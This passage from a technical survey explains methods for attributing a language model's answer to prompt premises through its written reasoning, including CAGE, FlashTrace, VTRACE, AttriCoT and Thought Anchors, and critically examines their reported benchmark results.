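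Ye and colleagues ran each method on the final answer only. They ranked the ten examples by score and ignored the score that went to the reasoning, apart from recording its share of the total:

| Method | Key example ranked first | Key example in top two | Share of attribution on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Input times gradient | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
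| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |

Guessing would again give 10% on first place and 20% on the top two. With a few hundred questions, chance can easily move a 10% score by two points or more, so most of the first-place results are hard to distinguish from guessing. Gradient norm did clearly better than guessing on the top two, and Ye and colleagues conclude that it was still the best method, although input times gradient was slightly ahead on first place. The first-place order reversed when they scored each example by its highest-scoring token, which gave gradient norm 14.5% and input times gradient 9.9%.

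Leave-one-out changed the most. It ranked the key example first 92.2% of the time when Gemma-2-2B answered this task directly, and 11.3% of the time here. The models are different, so written reasoning may not account for the whole drop. But we would expect a drop if the reasoning already contains "add two", because the model can then get the final answer from that sentence, and removing the example after the reasoning is written has little effect. In that case, leave-one-out would be right to attribute the answer mostly to the reasoning, even though the model needed the example to write it.

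## Tracing an answer through generated reasoning back to the prompt

When a model writes out its reasoning first, the answer often repeats something it has just written. Given the prompt about Ana's locker, a model might write "Ana's number is 14, and 14 plus 3 is 17. The pool code is 17." The final 17 copies the earlier one, so a method that explains the final token will give most of the credit to the earlier 17 and little to the prompt sentences that supplied the 14 and the 3.

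Those scores can be correct but unhelpful, because an auditor who wants to know which premises led to the answer learns only that the model copied its own conclusion.

Direct attribution scores prompt tokens only by their immediate effect on the answer. Propagated attribution adds the influence that reaches the answer through the reasoning trace, the text the model generates between the prompt and the answer.

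### How much credit the trace absorbs

Pan and colleagues measured the problem on RULER's variable-tracking task, which Qwen-3 8B solved correctly both when it answered immediately and when it reasoned first. AttnLRP assigned about 80% of the credit to the reasoning trace, rising to over 90% as the trace got longer. The recovery rate for the key prompt tokens was 26% when the model answered directly and below 10% when it reasoned first. A random ordering would average 10%.

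The recovery rate excludes the scores of generated tokens, so a larger share of credit going to those tokens can't lower it by itself. The credit that remained in the prompt must also have gone to the wrong tokens.

According to the paper's appendix, this experiment used a single example, and the recovery figures come from leave-one-out. The main text describes the whole test as using AttnLRP, so the two halves of the finding seem to come from different methods.

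The share of credit assigned to the reasoning also depends on the attribution method. In Ye and colleagues' test with written reasoning, leave-one-out assigned the reasoning more than three times the share that input times gradient did, but neither method did much better than guessing. A method can therefore assign most of the credit to the prompt and still credit the wrong parts of it.

Some broader evidence also suggests that direct attribution mostly credits text near the answer. *Tokengeist* (2026) studies conversations with AI agents, where the source of a statement may lie several turns back. When the source was two steps away, direct attribution gave any credit to fewer than 20% of the true source turns. Tracing each turn back through its own context gave credit to more than 50% of them at every distance.

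Tracing also helped when the scores came from a text-matching method that doesn't use the model's internals. It raised the share of sources found from 58.5% to 80.7% on one dataset and from 39.8% to 76.5% on the other. Part of the gain must therefore come from each turn's text resembling its source, and finding the right source by resemblance doesn't show that the model used it.

Pan and colleagues kept only correct answers, so an auditor investigating an error may get even less from direct attribution than their results suggest. *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compares correct and incorrect traces for the same prompts. In the model's early layers, correct traces kept a visible link to the question, while in incorrect traces most of the attribution fell on the current step and its immediate neighbours.

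### A worked example

Suppose the prompt contains the two sentences from the locker problem, and the model writes one step before answering:

- $p_1$, in the prompt: Ana's locker number is 14.
- $p_2$, in the prompt: The pool code is Ana's locker number plus 3.
- $g$, written by the model: Ana's number is 14.
- The answer: 17.

The step $g$ mostly repeats $p_1$, but $p_2$ also has some influence because it tells the model whose number to look up. The answer takes the 14 from $g$ and the rule from $p_2$. Some invented shares for this case are:

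| Text the model writes | Share from $p_1$ | Share from $p_2$ | Share from $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step $g$ | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Direct attribution looks only at the bottom row and drops the 0.70 that went to $g$. It favours $p_2$ over $p_1$ by five to one. Propagated attribution passes the 0.70 back to the sentences that $g$ came from:

$$p_1: \; 0.05 + 0.70 \times 0.90 = 0.68 \qquad p_2: \; 0.25 + 0.70 \times 0.10 = 0.32$$

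The order reverses, and $p_1$ now gets about twice as much credit as $p_2$. Equal shares would be just as easy to defend as 0.68 and 0.32, because the model needs both sentences. But someone reading the direct scores could easily have dismissed $p_1$ as irrelevant, and the propagated scores prevent that mistake.

### CAGE

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, turn this calculation into a general method called CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations). It can use any attribution method that explains one generated token at a time, which they call the base method. The graph has a node for each token or sentence, and each edge runs from earlier text to text the model generated later. CAGE works as follows:

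1. Run the base method on every piece of generated text, and record its score for each earlier piece. This gives a table $T$ with one row per generated piece.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each row by its total, so that the influences on each generated piece sum to one.
4. Add up the influence along every path from the prompt to the answer, multiplying the edge weights along each path.

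If $A$ is the normalised table, padded with rows of zeros for the prompt, then steps 2 to 4 are

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)} \qquad Y = A(I - A)^{-1} = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ holds the direct influences, $A^2$ holds those that pass through one intermediate piece, and so on. The series ends because influence can only run forwards in the text. In the locker example, the answer's row of $A$ is (0.05, 0.25, 0.70, 0) and its row of $A^2$ is (0.63, 0.07, 0, 0). Adding them gives 0.68 for $p_1$ and 0.32 for $p_2$, as before. If the answer has several sentences, CAGE adds up their rows.

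The closed form is safer to implement because Walker and Ewetz's other version, which works through the trace step by step, includes only paths with at most one intermediate piece if read literally.

#### Coverage on arithmetic problems

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on three datasets, using five base methods and two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They scored whole sentences. In Facts, the model reads nine claims from Wikipedia and lists three of them. Math consists of arithmetic word problems with the line "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. MoreHopQA adds a further step to multi-hop questions, such as counting the letters between the first and last letters of a film director's first name.

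On Math, they measured attribution coverage, the share of real sentences that receive roughly equal credit. With $k$ real sentences, an equal share is $1/k$, and a sentence counts as covered if its share of the total attribution is between half and one and a half times that. CAGE improved coverage by 40% on average and by 134% at most. These are the results for two of the four models:

| Base method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, CAGE | Qwen 3 4B, direct | Qwen 3 4B, CAGE |
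|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.382 | 0.414 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.353 | 0.378 |
| Context length probing | 0.441 | 0.502 | 0.368 | 0.456 |
| ReAGent | 0.309 | 0.472 | 0.196 | 0.458 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.191 | 0.442 |

ReAGent replaces parts of the input with plausible alternatives from another language model. In Walker and Ewetz's version, context length probing removes sentences, as leave-one-out does, but measures the change in the whole predicted distribution.

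The gains vary widely. Averaged over all four models, they are about 87% for leave-one-out and ReAGent, 15% for context length probing, and 6% for the two methods based on integrated gradients. CAGE slightly lowered coverage in three of the 20 comparisons, all with gradient-based methods on the 8B models. The 134% improvement was for ReAGent on Qwen 3 4B, which started from a coverage of only 0.196.

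Coverage is also a weak measure because a method can score well by spreading credit evenly. The published example alternates real and unrelated sentences. If a prompt in that format has four real sentences and three unrelated ones, a method that scores all seven equally gives each real sentence 1/7 of the credit, or about 0.143. This is within the accepted range of 0.125 to 0.375, so the method would get perfect coverage without distinguishing real sentences from unrelated ones. Propagation may even out credit because it mixes the scores of many generated sentences, so some of the improvement could come from this effect.

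#### Deletion scores

The deletion scores are more convincing, though the gains are smaller. CAGE beat direct attribution in all 120 comparisons across three datasets, four models, five base methods and two scores (RISE and MAS). The average improvement was 11% on Facts and MoreHopQA and 16% on Math. ReAGent and leave-one-out again gained the most. On MoreHopQA with Qwen 3 8B, the RISE score (lower is better) fell from 0.305 to 0.230 for leave-one-out, but only from 0.383 to 0.369 for attention times integrated gradients. On Facts with the same model, the score for context length probing barely changed, from 0.185 to 0.184.

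It makes sense that ReAGent and leave-one-out gain a lot from propagation. With the trace in place, replacing or removing one prompt sentence often has almost no direct effect on the final answer, even if that sentence strongly affected an early step, and propagation recovers that early effect.

### FlashTrace

Running a base method on every generated token is slow when the trace has thousands of them. FlashTrace (Pan et al., ICML 2026) computes attribution for many tokens at once and traces it back for only a few steps.

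#### The proximity measure

FlashTrace builds on information flow routes. In each layer of a transformer, a token's new vector $y$ is the sum of several contributions: the vector carried over from the previous layer, the outputs of the attention heads, and the output of a feed-forward network. Attention is the part that brings in information from other tokens. The importance of a contribution $z$ is the amount by which $y$ would shrink without it:

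$$\text{Proximity}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

The notation $\lVert y \rVert_1$ means the sum of the absolute values in $y$. If $y = (4, 2)$ and $z = (3, 0)$, removing $z$ leaves $(1, 2)$, so the total falls from 6 to 3 and the proximity is 3. If $z = (-1, 0)$, removing it leaves $(5, 2)$, so the total rises to 7. The proximity is then 0, because a contribution that works against the result is scored as zero rather than as a negative number.

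FlashTrace normalises these values and sums them across layers and attention heads to get a score for each token. Pan and colleagues say that proximity measures how much of a token's information reaches the target, not the token's causal effect on it. They rely on deletion tests to show that proximity and causal effect are correlated.

#### Explaining a whole span

To explain several target tokens, one could calculate proximity for each and average the results. FlashTrace instead adds the target vectors together first and calculates proximity once for the sum. This saves time because of how attention works. What source token $j$ contributes to target token $i$ through one attention head is the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ times a vector $v_j$ that doesn't depend on $i$. The contribution to a whole span $S$ is then

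$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The method can add up the attention weights, which are single numbers, and do the compute-heavy vector calculation only once for each source token, however long the span is.

FlashTrace can lose information because it adds the target tokens' vectors before measuring a source's effect. If a source pushes two of those vectors in opposite directions, the effects cancel. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not see it harm their results.

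#### The recursive hop

The first pass explains the final answer and gives a score to every earlier token. Let $w^{(0)}$ be these scores, scaled to sum to one, and let $\rho_0$ be the total that falls on the trace. The second pass explains the trace itself, with each trace token weighted by the score it got in the first pass, so it concentrates on the steps that mattered for the answer. This produces new scores $w^{(1)}$, and the process can repeat. The final score for each prompt token is

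$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \cdots$$

In the locker example, $\rho_0$ is 0.70 and the second pass gives $p_1$ and $p_2$ scores of 0.90 and 0.10. The result is again 0.68 and 0.32, because there is only one intermediate step. With a longer trace, CAGE follows every path back to the prompt, but FlashTrace stops after one recursive hop. If 80% of the credit fell on the trace in both passes, the prompt would receive 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20, or 36% of the total, and FlashTrace would leave the other 64% unassigned. The missing credit doesn't affect the ranking of prompt tokens if it would have gone to the same places, but leaving it out could hide a premise that the model used only at the start of a long derivation.

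### Results on MATH and MoreHopQA

MATH is a set of competition problems with step-by-step solutions. Pan and colleagues had Qwen-3 8B solve problems from MATH and MoreHopQA, took 100 correct answers from each, and calculated deletion scores for six methods. Lower is better throughout:

| Method | MATH, RISE | MoreHopQA, RISE | MATH, MAS | MoreHopQA, MAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | 0.348 | 0.128 | 0.446 | 0.205 |
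| Information flow routes | 0.354 | 0.146 | 0.490 | 0.228 |
| Context length probing | 0.362 | 0.249 | 0.491 | 0.348 |
| AttnLRP | 0.368 | 0.286 | 0.524 | 0.458 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.380 | 0.249 | 0.520 | 0.347 |
| ReAGent | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.536 | 0.368 |

FlashTrace has the best score in every column. Its RISE score, where lower is better, is 12% below the best baseline, information flow routes, on MoreHopQA, but only about 2% below it on MATH. Pan and colleagues give no error bars, so that 0.006 difference over 100 problems may be chance. With Llama 3.1 8B, the margin on MATH is wider, at 0.391 against 0.435.

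On MoreHopQA, the choice of base method mattered more than propagation. Although information flow routes is a direct method, it beat AttnLRP by 0.140, while FlashTrace beat information flow routes by 0.018.

#### Why the margin on MATH is small

All six methods have similar RISE scores on MATH, between 0.348 and 0.388. On MoreHopQA they range from 0.128 to 0.286. A likely reason is that a MoreHopQA prompt contains much text the question doesn't need, so a method can do well by separating the relevant sentences from the rest. A MATH problem, taken from a competition, contains little except its conditions. If nearly every phrase matters, the order in which the test removes them affects the score less.

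Pan and colleagues' own analysis of failures fits this explanation. FlashTrace works best when a few distinct tokens carry the evidence, such as names in a multi-hop question. When many tokens each contribute a little, it spreads the credit thinly among them, and important tokens may fall outside the top ranks. It can also give too much credit to formatting and connecting words. In such cases, Pan and colleagues recommend treating the scores as a rough guide to where the evidence is.

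The deletion test may reduce the differences further. It removes parts of the prompt, keeps the trace fixed, and measures the probability of the trace and answer together. A MATH solution usually restates the problem's numbers early on, so the model can predict much of the later working from the earlier lines of the solution. Removing a key condition from the prompt would therefore mainly affect the probability of the first few lines.

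#### Whether the recursive hop helps

Pan and colleagues also ran FlashTrace on MoreHopQA with different numbers of recursive hops:

| Recursive hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

The FlashTrace paper says that direct attribution performs poorly and that one hop improves it significantly, but their scores here are almost the same. Without recursion, FlashTrace scores 0.127, well ahead of information flow routes at 0.146 (lower is better). Its advantage on this dataset therefore seems to come from explaining the answer as a single span rather than from tracing credit through the reasoning.

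Another comparison in the same paper shows that propagation can help on MoreHopQA, even though adding a hop to FlashTrace does not. To check how much accuracy FlashTrace gives up for speed, Pan and colleagues applied information flow routes to each reasoning token separately and traced the credit back in full. This exhaustive version scored 0.116 on RISE, against 0.146 for direct attribution with the same base method.

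FlashTrace trails the exhaustive version by 0.012, which is two thirds of FlashTrace's lead over information flow routes, though Pan and colleagues say the two versions match. But FlashTrace took only 0.72 seconds per example, compared with 11.2 for the exhaustive version. Pan and colleagues describe the exhaustive version as similar to CAGE, but they did not test CAGE directly.

#### Speed

FlashTrace's speed advantage is largest for long outputs. With a 100-token prompt and a 5,000-token generated span, it took under 20 seconds, while information flow routes took over 38 minutes, more than 130 times as long. Integrated gradients ran out of memory on most of the longer prompts, even with 400 GB available.

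The speed difference is much smaller when the baseline only has to explain a short answer. On multi-hop questions with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, compared with 12.7 for information flow routes and 2.6 for AttnLRP. FlashTrace offers little speed advantage for computing direct scores for a one-word answer, but it could save hours when explaining a long trace or a block of code.

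Memory can also be a constraint, because FlashTrace needs the attention weights from every layer. Storing them for a 2,048-token prompt on a 4-billion-parameter model brought total memory use to 35 GB. Recalculating them layer by layer reduced this to 13 GB but made the method 42% slower.

### The assumptions behind propagation

CAGE and FlashTrace both treat influence as a quantity that flows backwards through the text and divides at each step. They assume that the shares multiply along a path, that negative influence can be left out, and that small errors at each step don't add up to a large one.

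#### Linear flow

Suppose the prompt also gives Ben's locker number, and the model writes "Ana's number is 14 and Ben's is 20" before answering 17. Half of that sentence's influence comes from the fact about Ana and half from the fact about Ben. If the sentence accounts for 0.70 of the influence on the answer, propagation assigns 0.35 to each fact. But the model used only the 14 to get its answer, so changing Ben's number would have had no effect. Multiplying shares can't show which part of a step the model later used. Scoring tokens instead of sentences reduces this problem, but a single token's vector can also carry information about several facts.

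Walker and Ewetz reply that they don't intend to reproduce everything a transformer does. They argue that linear approximations expose the main factors behind an output, and point out that LIME, integrated gradients, attention rollout and relevance propagation all use them. This shows that the assumption is common in the field, but not how accurate it is for a particular trace. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) fits linear equations to the links between reasoning steps and lists the equations' limited expressiveness as a weakness.

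Dividing each row by its total also assumes that each step comes entirely from the text before it. If removing one prompt sentence lowers a step's log-probability by 0.01 and removing another lowers it by 0.03, CAGE gives them shares of 0.25 and 0.75, the same as if the drops were 1 and 3. A step such as "a week has seven days" may come almost entirely from what the model learned in training, yet CAGE passes all of that step's credit back to the prompt. The prompt's scores for a one-sentence answer always sum to one, even if the model hardly used the prompt.

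Walker and Ewetz tested the value of this normalisation on 100 MoreHopQA questions. These are the RISE scores:

| Version | Leave-one-out, Qwen 3 8B | Leave-one-out, Qwen 3 14B | Attention times integrated gradients, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution | 0.241 | 0.179 | 0.364 |
| CAGE | 0.186 | 0.139 | 0.351 |
| CAGE without dividing by the total | 0.212 | 0.183 | 0.346 |

For leave-one-out, normalisation clearly helps, and on the larger model propagation without it was slightly worse than direct attribution. Unnormalised weights can exceed one and grow as they multiply along a path. For attention times integrated gradients, results were slightly better with unnormalised rows. Relaxing the constraints therefore makes results consistently worse only for leave-one-out, although Walker and Ewetz conclude that it does so in general.

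#### Negative influence

A model may write a false start, such as "the code might be 23", and then correct it. Suppose a premise makes the false start less likely, and the false start makes the correct answer less likely. The premise then indirectly supports the correct answer, because the two negative effects combine into a positive one. CAGE sets both effects to zero, so it omits this indirect support.

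Walker and Ewetz accept that negative scores can carry useful information. They exclude these scores because propagating them made the signs keep flipping, produced very large totals, and cancelled out the credit of some important prompt sentences. Cancellation can be correct, though, because a premise can have opposing effects that balance out.

Their tests give little evidence about negative scores specifically. With leave-one-out on Qwen 3 8B, unnormalised CAGE scored 0.212 without negative scores and 0.214 with them. They didn't test a version that kept the signs but still controlled the totals. Liang and colleagues report that DeltaTrace, which gives signed scores, did much better than FlashTrace on MoreHopQA, with RISE scores of 0.059 against 0.111 on Qwen3-8B and 0.169 against 0.236 on the newer Qwen3.5-9B. This could be because FlashTrace discards negative influence. But DeltaTrace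 divides up a measured change in the response's probability, which is close to what a deletion score measures, so it might have an advantage even without the signs.

#### Errors over many steps

If every step sends 10% of the credit to the wrong place and none of it returns, 73% is still in the right place after three steps, but only 35% after ten. Pan and colleagues suggest that accumulating noise made FlashTrace's scores slightly worse with two and three hops. An auditor should therefore trust a propagated score less when it depends on many steps, even if each step looks reasonable.

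Some errors are systematic. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, argue that simply propagating raw attention weights gives too little credit to early premises and too much to tokens near the answer. Part of the influence flows into formatting and abandoned ideas that never contribute to the answer, and the losses build up over long paths. Their method, FlowTracer, corrects each edge weight $W_{ik}$ from token $i$ to a later token $k$:

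$$W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\, h(k)}{h(i)}$$

Here $h(i)$ is the total weight of all paths from token $i$ to the answer. An edge into a dead end gets a weight of zero, and the outgoing weights of every remaining token sum to one. CAGE instead avoids dead ends by starting from the answer and working backwards, so it only visits text that has a path to the answer.

Dong and colleagues designed FlowTracer to find important tokens for use in training, and checked it by intervening on the model. On GSM8K, blocking attention to the 20% of tokens with the most flow changed 45.9% of the answers when the model regenerated its reasoning. Blocking a random 20% changed 29.5%, and blocking the 20% with the least flow changed 14.9%. This is good evidence that the high-flow tokens matter, but many of them are punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated symbols, from which an auditor would learn little about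 the premises.

### Propagation from text to images

VTRACE, by Yuan and colleagues, extends propagated attribution to models that reason about images. It treats small patches of the image as tokens alongside the words of the prompt. Like CAGE, it adds up every path in closed form, where $\hat{W}$ is the table of direct influences and $\gamma$ sets how much longer paths count:

$$R = \gamma \hat{W} + \gamma^2 \hat{W}^2 + \gamma^3 \hat{W}^3 + \cdots = (I - \gamma \hat{W})^{-1} - I$$

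With $\gamma = 1$, this is the same sum as in CAGE. VTRACE differs mainly in dividing the whole table by its largest entry instead of making each row sum to one. It then rescales the image and text scores using the two-part Shapley calculation described earlier, because direct methods tend to rank words far above image patches.

In one example, the evidence for an answer was a police officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the relevant patch 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding all the paths raised it to second. Yuan and colleagues found the same tendency in aggregate. The image's share of the credit for an answer was 0.7% under direct attribution, 6.2% with paths of up to eight edges, and 8.5% with all paths. This suggests that stopping after one or two hops can miss evidence that many weak paths carry.

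Propagation made a much clearer difference in VTRACE than in FlashTrace. Removing it raised VTRACE's RISE deletion score for images and text together from 0.187 to 0.273, where lower is better. The full method had the best RISE scores on all six visual reasoning benchmarks, with average deletion scores 18% lower than the strongest baseline's. It also led on incorrect answers, which Pan and colleagues had excluded from their main tests.

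Yuan and colleagues' results also show that propagation doesn't guarantee an improvement. FlowTracer, one of their baselines, did about as well as information flow routes, which they ran as a direct method. When they added path summing to information flow routes, a $\gamma$ of about 0.5 worked best, which halves a path's weight for each extra edge. With VTRACE's own scores, $\gamma = 1$ worked best. Counting long paths in full seems to be worthwhile only when the direct scores multiplied along them are good enough.

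VTRACE has trouble when the written reasoning doesn't mention what the model saw. In a picture with several balls, it found the balls but also credited a player and the edge of a table. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it can miss important regions that the trace doesn't clearly reflect. The same could happen with a premise in a text prompt. If the premise influenced the answer without affecting the written steps, propagation adds nothing to the premise's direct score, and the credit passing through the trace goes to other premises.

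## Checking whether the written reasoning carried the answer

Propagated attribution assumes that the prompt shaped the trace and the trace led to the answer. In the worked example of the locker problem, 0.70 of the credit passed back through the step "Ana's number is 14". If the model had already worked out 17 before writing that step, the credit belongs to whatever it used instead.

The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) proposes conditions for concluding that a model's answer depended on its written reasoning. Changing a relevant step should change the answer, and the same amount of extra computation without the step's content should not have the same effect. The answer also should not already be fixed in the model's internal state before the written reasoning reaches it. Higher accuracy with written reasoning isn't enough evidence, because longer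 reasoning also gives the model more computation.

### Swapping a premise

A direct test is to change a premise and check whether the change affects the answer through the written reasoning or independently of it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) does this for hints added to a prompt. It uses causal mediation analysis to split a hint's effect into a direct part, measured with the written reasoning held fixed, and an indirect part that passes through the reasoning.

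In the locker problem, we could change Ana's number from 14 to 20, which should change the answer from 17 to 23. Let $x$ be the original prompt and $c$ the steps the model writes for it, and let $x'$ and $c'$ be the changed prompt and its steps. If $v(x, c)$ is the probability of answering 23, then

$$\text{total} = v(x', c') - v(x, c)$$
$$\text{direct} = v(x', c) - v(x, c) \qquad \text{indirect} = v(x, c') - v(x, c)$$

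Suppose the total effect is 1. If the original prompt with the new steps gives 23 a probability of 0.9, and the new prompt with the old steps gives it 0.1, the model mostly took the number from its written steps. If the two values are reversed, it mostly took the number from the prompt, and the written steps had little effect. The two effects may not add up to the total, because the model may answer 23 only when the prompt and the steps match.

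Leave-one-out with the reasoning trace kept in place estimates a premise's direct effect on the answer. A propagated score is meant to reflect the total effect, which includes any effect that passes through the trace. The swap can be used to check either estimate.

The steps should stop before they first state the answer. A model that has written "The pool code is 17" will usually repeat it, even if the answer was already fixed before it wrote anything. In the mixed runs, the steps also contradict the prompt, so the model may correct a step that has 14 where the prompt has 20. Testers should read some of the continuations to check for this.

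Interventions on the reasoning trace suggest that it often affects the answer, but not always. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts hints into the reasoning of three open-weight models, compares the responses with normal ones over 45,000 generations in all, and reports that the inserted text changes outputs. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) replaces the model's internal activations at the trace tokens and compares the performance loss with that from matched control replacements. In some cases the written reasoning looked plausible but had almost no effect. Models tuned for reasoning tended to depend on their traces more than larger models without that tuning, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

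### Resampling and blocking sentences

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the written steps that mattered, which swapping a premise doesn't identify. They studied 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten MATH problems that the model solves 25–75% of the time. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

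Their main method measures how much a sentence $S_i$ changes the final answer:

1. Cut the trace just before $S_i$ and have the model write the rest 100 times. Record the final answers.
2. Do the same with $S_i$ kept in place.
3. From the first group, keep only the continuations that open with a sentence $T_i$ whose meaning differs from that of $S_i$, as judged by a text-similarity score.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

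If $A'$ is the answer without $S_i$ and $A$ the answer with it, the importance of $S_i$ is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Sentences that state a plan or reconsider an earlier step had more effect than those that recall a fact or do a calculation. An older method interrupts the trace after each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately. By that measure, calculations matter most, but an earlier plan may already have made them inevitable.

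One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's early reasoning leads toward 20, because it counts four binary digits for each 6 and overlooks that leading zeros don't count. In sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal instead, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Under resampling, expected accuracy falls over sentences 6 to 12 and rises sharply at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show this rise, presumably because the model has only begun the conversion and can't yet give 19.

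The second method blocks attention. Bogdan and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and attention head, and measured how much the model's predictions changed for each later sentence. The rest of the trace stays fixed, so this estimates direct effects between sentences, while resampling estimates total effects because everything after the resampling point can change.

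Blocking and resampling agreed only weakly. Their scores for pairs of sentences were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was 0.20 (1 would be perfect agreement). It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where direct and total effects should be more alike. A third method, based on attention heads that focus on a few particular sentences, had a correlation of 0.22 with resampling. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between blocking and resampling substantial, since the two measure different things and resampling is noisy. For an auditor, though, correlations this low mean that the methods would often pick out different steps, so one can't replace another.

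Resampling can also miss the importance of a step that the model would write again. If we remove "Ana's number is 14" and the model restates it two sentences later, the answer stays the same and the step looks unimportant. *Thought Branches* (2025) finds that removed content often comes back, and proposes measuring importance only when the content is absent from the whole trace. Without that condition, resampling underrates restated steps just as leave-one-out underrates repeated facts. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention has a different weakness, which is that the model has to process input unlike any it was trained on.

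Resampling also takes a lot of compute. An average trace has 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each requires about 14,400 in total, many of them thousands of tokens long.

### Scoring every step with fewer runs

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoids generating new text. It divides the prompt into units $x_1, \dots, x_S$ and the output into units $y_1, \dots, y_T$, typically sentences or steps, with the final answer at the end. It then fits a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that describe how each output unit depends on the units before it:

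$$\log P(y_t) \approx \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau) + \gamma_t$$

Here $I$ is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it has been removed. The log-probability is an average per token. $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the importance of prompt unit $s$ for step $t$, $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the importance of an earlier step $\tau$ for step $t$, and $\gamma_t$ is a constant.

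To estimate the coefficients, AttriCoT removes one unit at a time and runs the model once over the remaining text. Each run gives the new log-probability of every later unit, so the number of runs is $S + T$, which grows linearly with the length of the text. A six-sentence prompt with a 144-sentence trace needs 150 runs.

When AttriCoT removes one unit at a time, the regression for each step has as many unknowns as distinct measurements. Without the optional penalty on large coefficients, the fit is exact and the coefficients are leave-one-out scores. AttriCoT will therefore miss a step that the trace repeats. A version with twice as many runs also removes random pairs of units, but its linear equation has no term for an interaction between them, and this version improved the results only slightly.

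The evaluation covers four reasoning models and five datasets: GSM8K, MATH500, GPQA (science questions), MMLU-Pro (general questions), and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). For each output unit, it removes up to 20% of the earlier units, starting with the highest-ranked, and plots the fall in log-probability. A larger area under this curve is better. The table gives the areas for GSM8K. "DS" marks models distilled from DeepSeek, and the last two rows show the best version for each model.

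| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| Thought Anchors, blocking | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Prompting a model to rank the units | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Changing attention in one layer | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

AttriCoT beats Thought Anchors by 3–19% on GSM8K and by 9–21% on MATH500, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. On ZebraLogic its lead is under 4%, and Thought Anchors is slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B. The test favours AttriCoT because both the method and the score measure how much removing a unit lowers a log-probability. The test also leaves out the resampling method from *Thought Anchors*, so it doesn't show whether AttriCoT finds the steps that would change the answer if the model wrote them differently.

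AttriCoT scores individual links, including those from each premise to each step, but it doesn't combine them into a score for a premise's total influence on the answer. To get that score, an auditor would have to add up the paths through the trace, as CAGE does, and accept the assumptions involved.

The scores in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* suggest that the prompt matters throughout a trace. The average influence of prompt units relative to all earlier units is high at the start, falls as the model builds on its own steps, and rises again in the middle or later part of the trace. Models may be returning to the prompt to verify an answer they have reached, but the paper leaves confirming this to future work.

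### Steps written after the answer is settled

If much of a trace comes after the model has its answer, an attribution method can credit those later steps even though they didn't contribute to the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the text comes after that point. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced the model to answer, and recorded its confidence. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence.

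They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on ZebraLogic, GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems. The change was usually abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma reached it after 13–23% of the trace on average and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%, depending on the dataset. After the boundary, the model often wrote doubts and checks, but its confidence in its answer stayed high.

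Scalena and colleagues then corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for competition problems, shifting each chosen number by up to 5:

| Numbers corrupted | Answer kept, corruption before the boundary | Answer kept, corruption after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven. Corrupting the later text left the model with the intact steps up to the boundary, while the test that corrupted the earlier text also removed everything after it, including any checks that might have caught the errors. Corrupting half the later numbers still changed 28% of the answers, so the model does read this text even if it doesn't need it.

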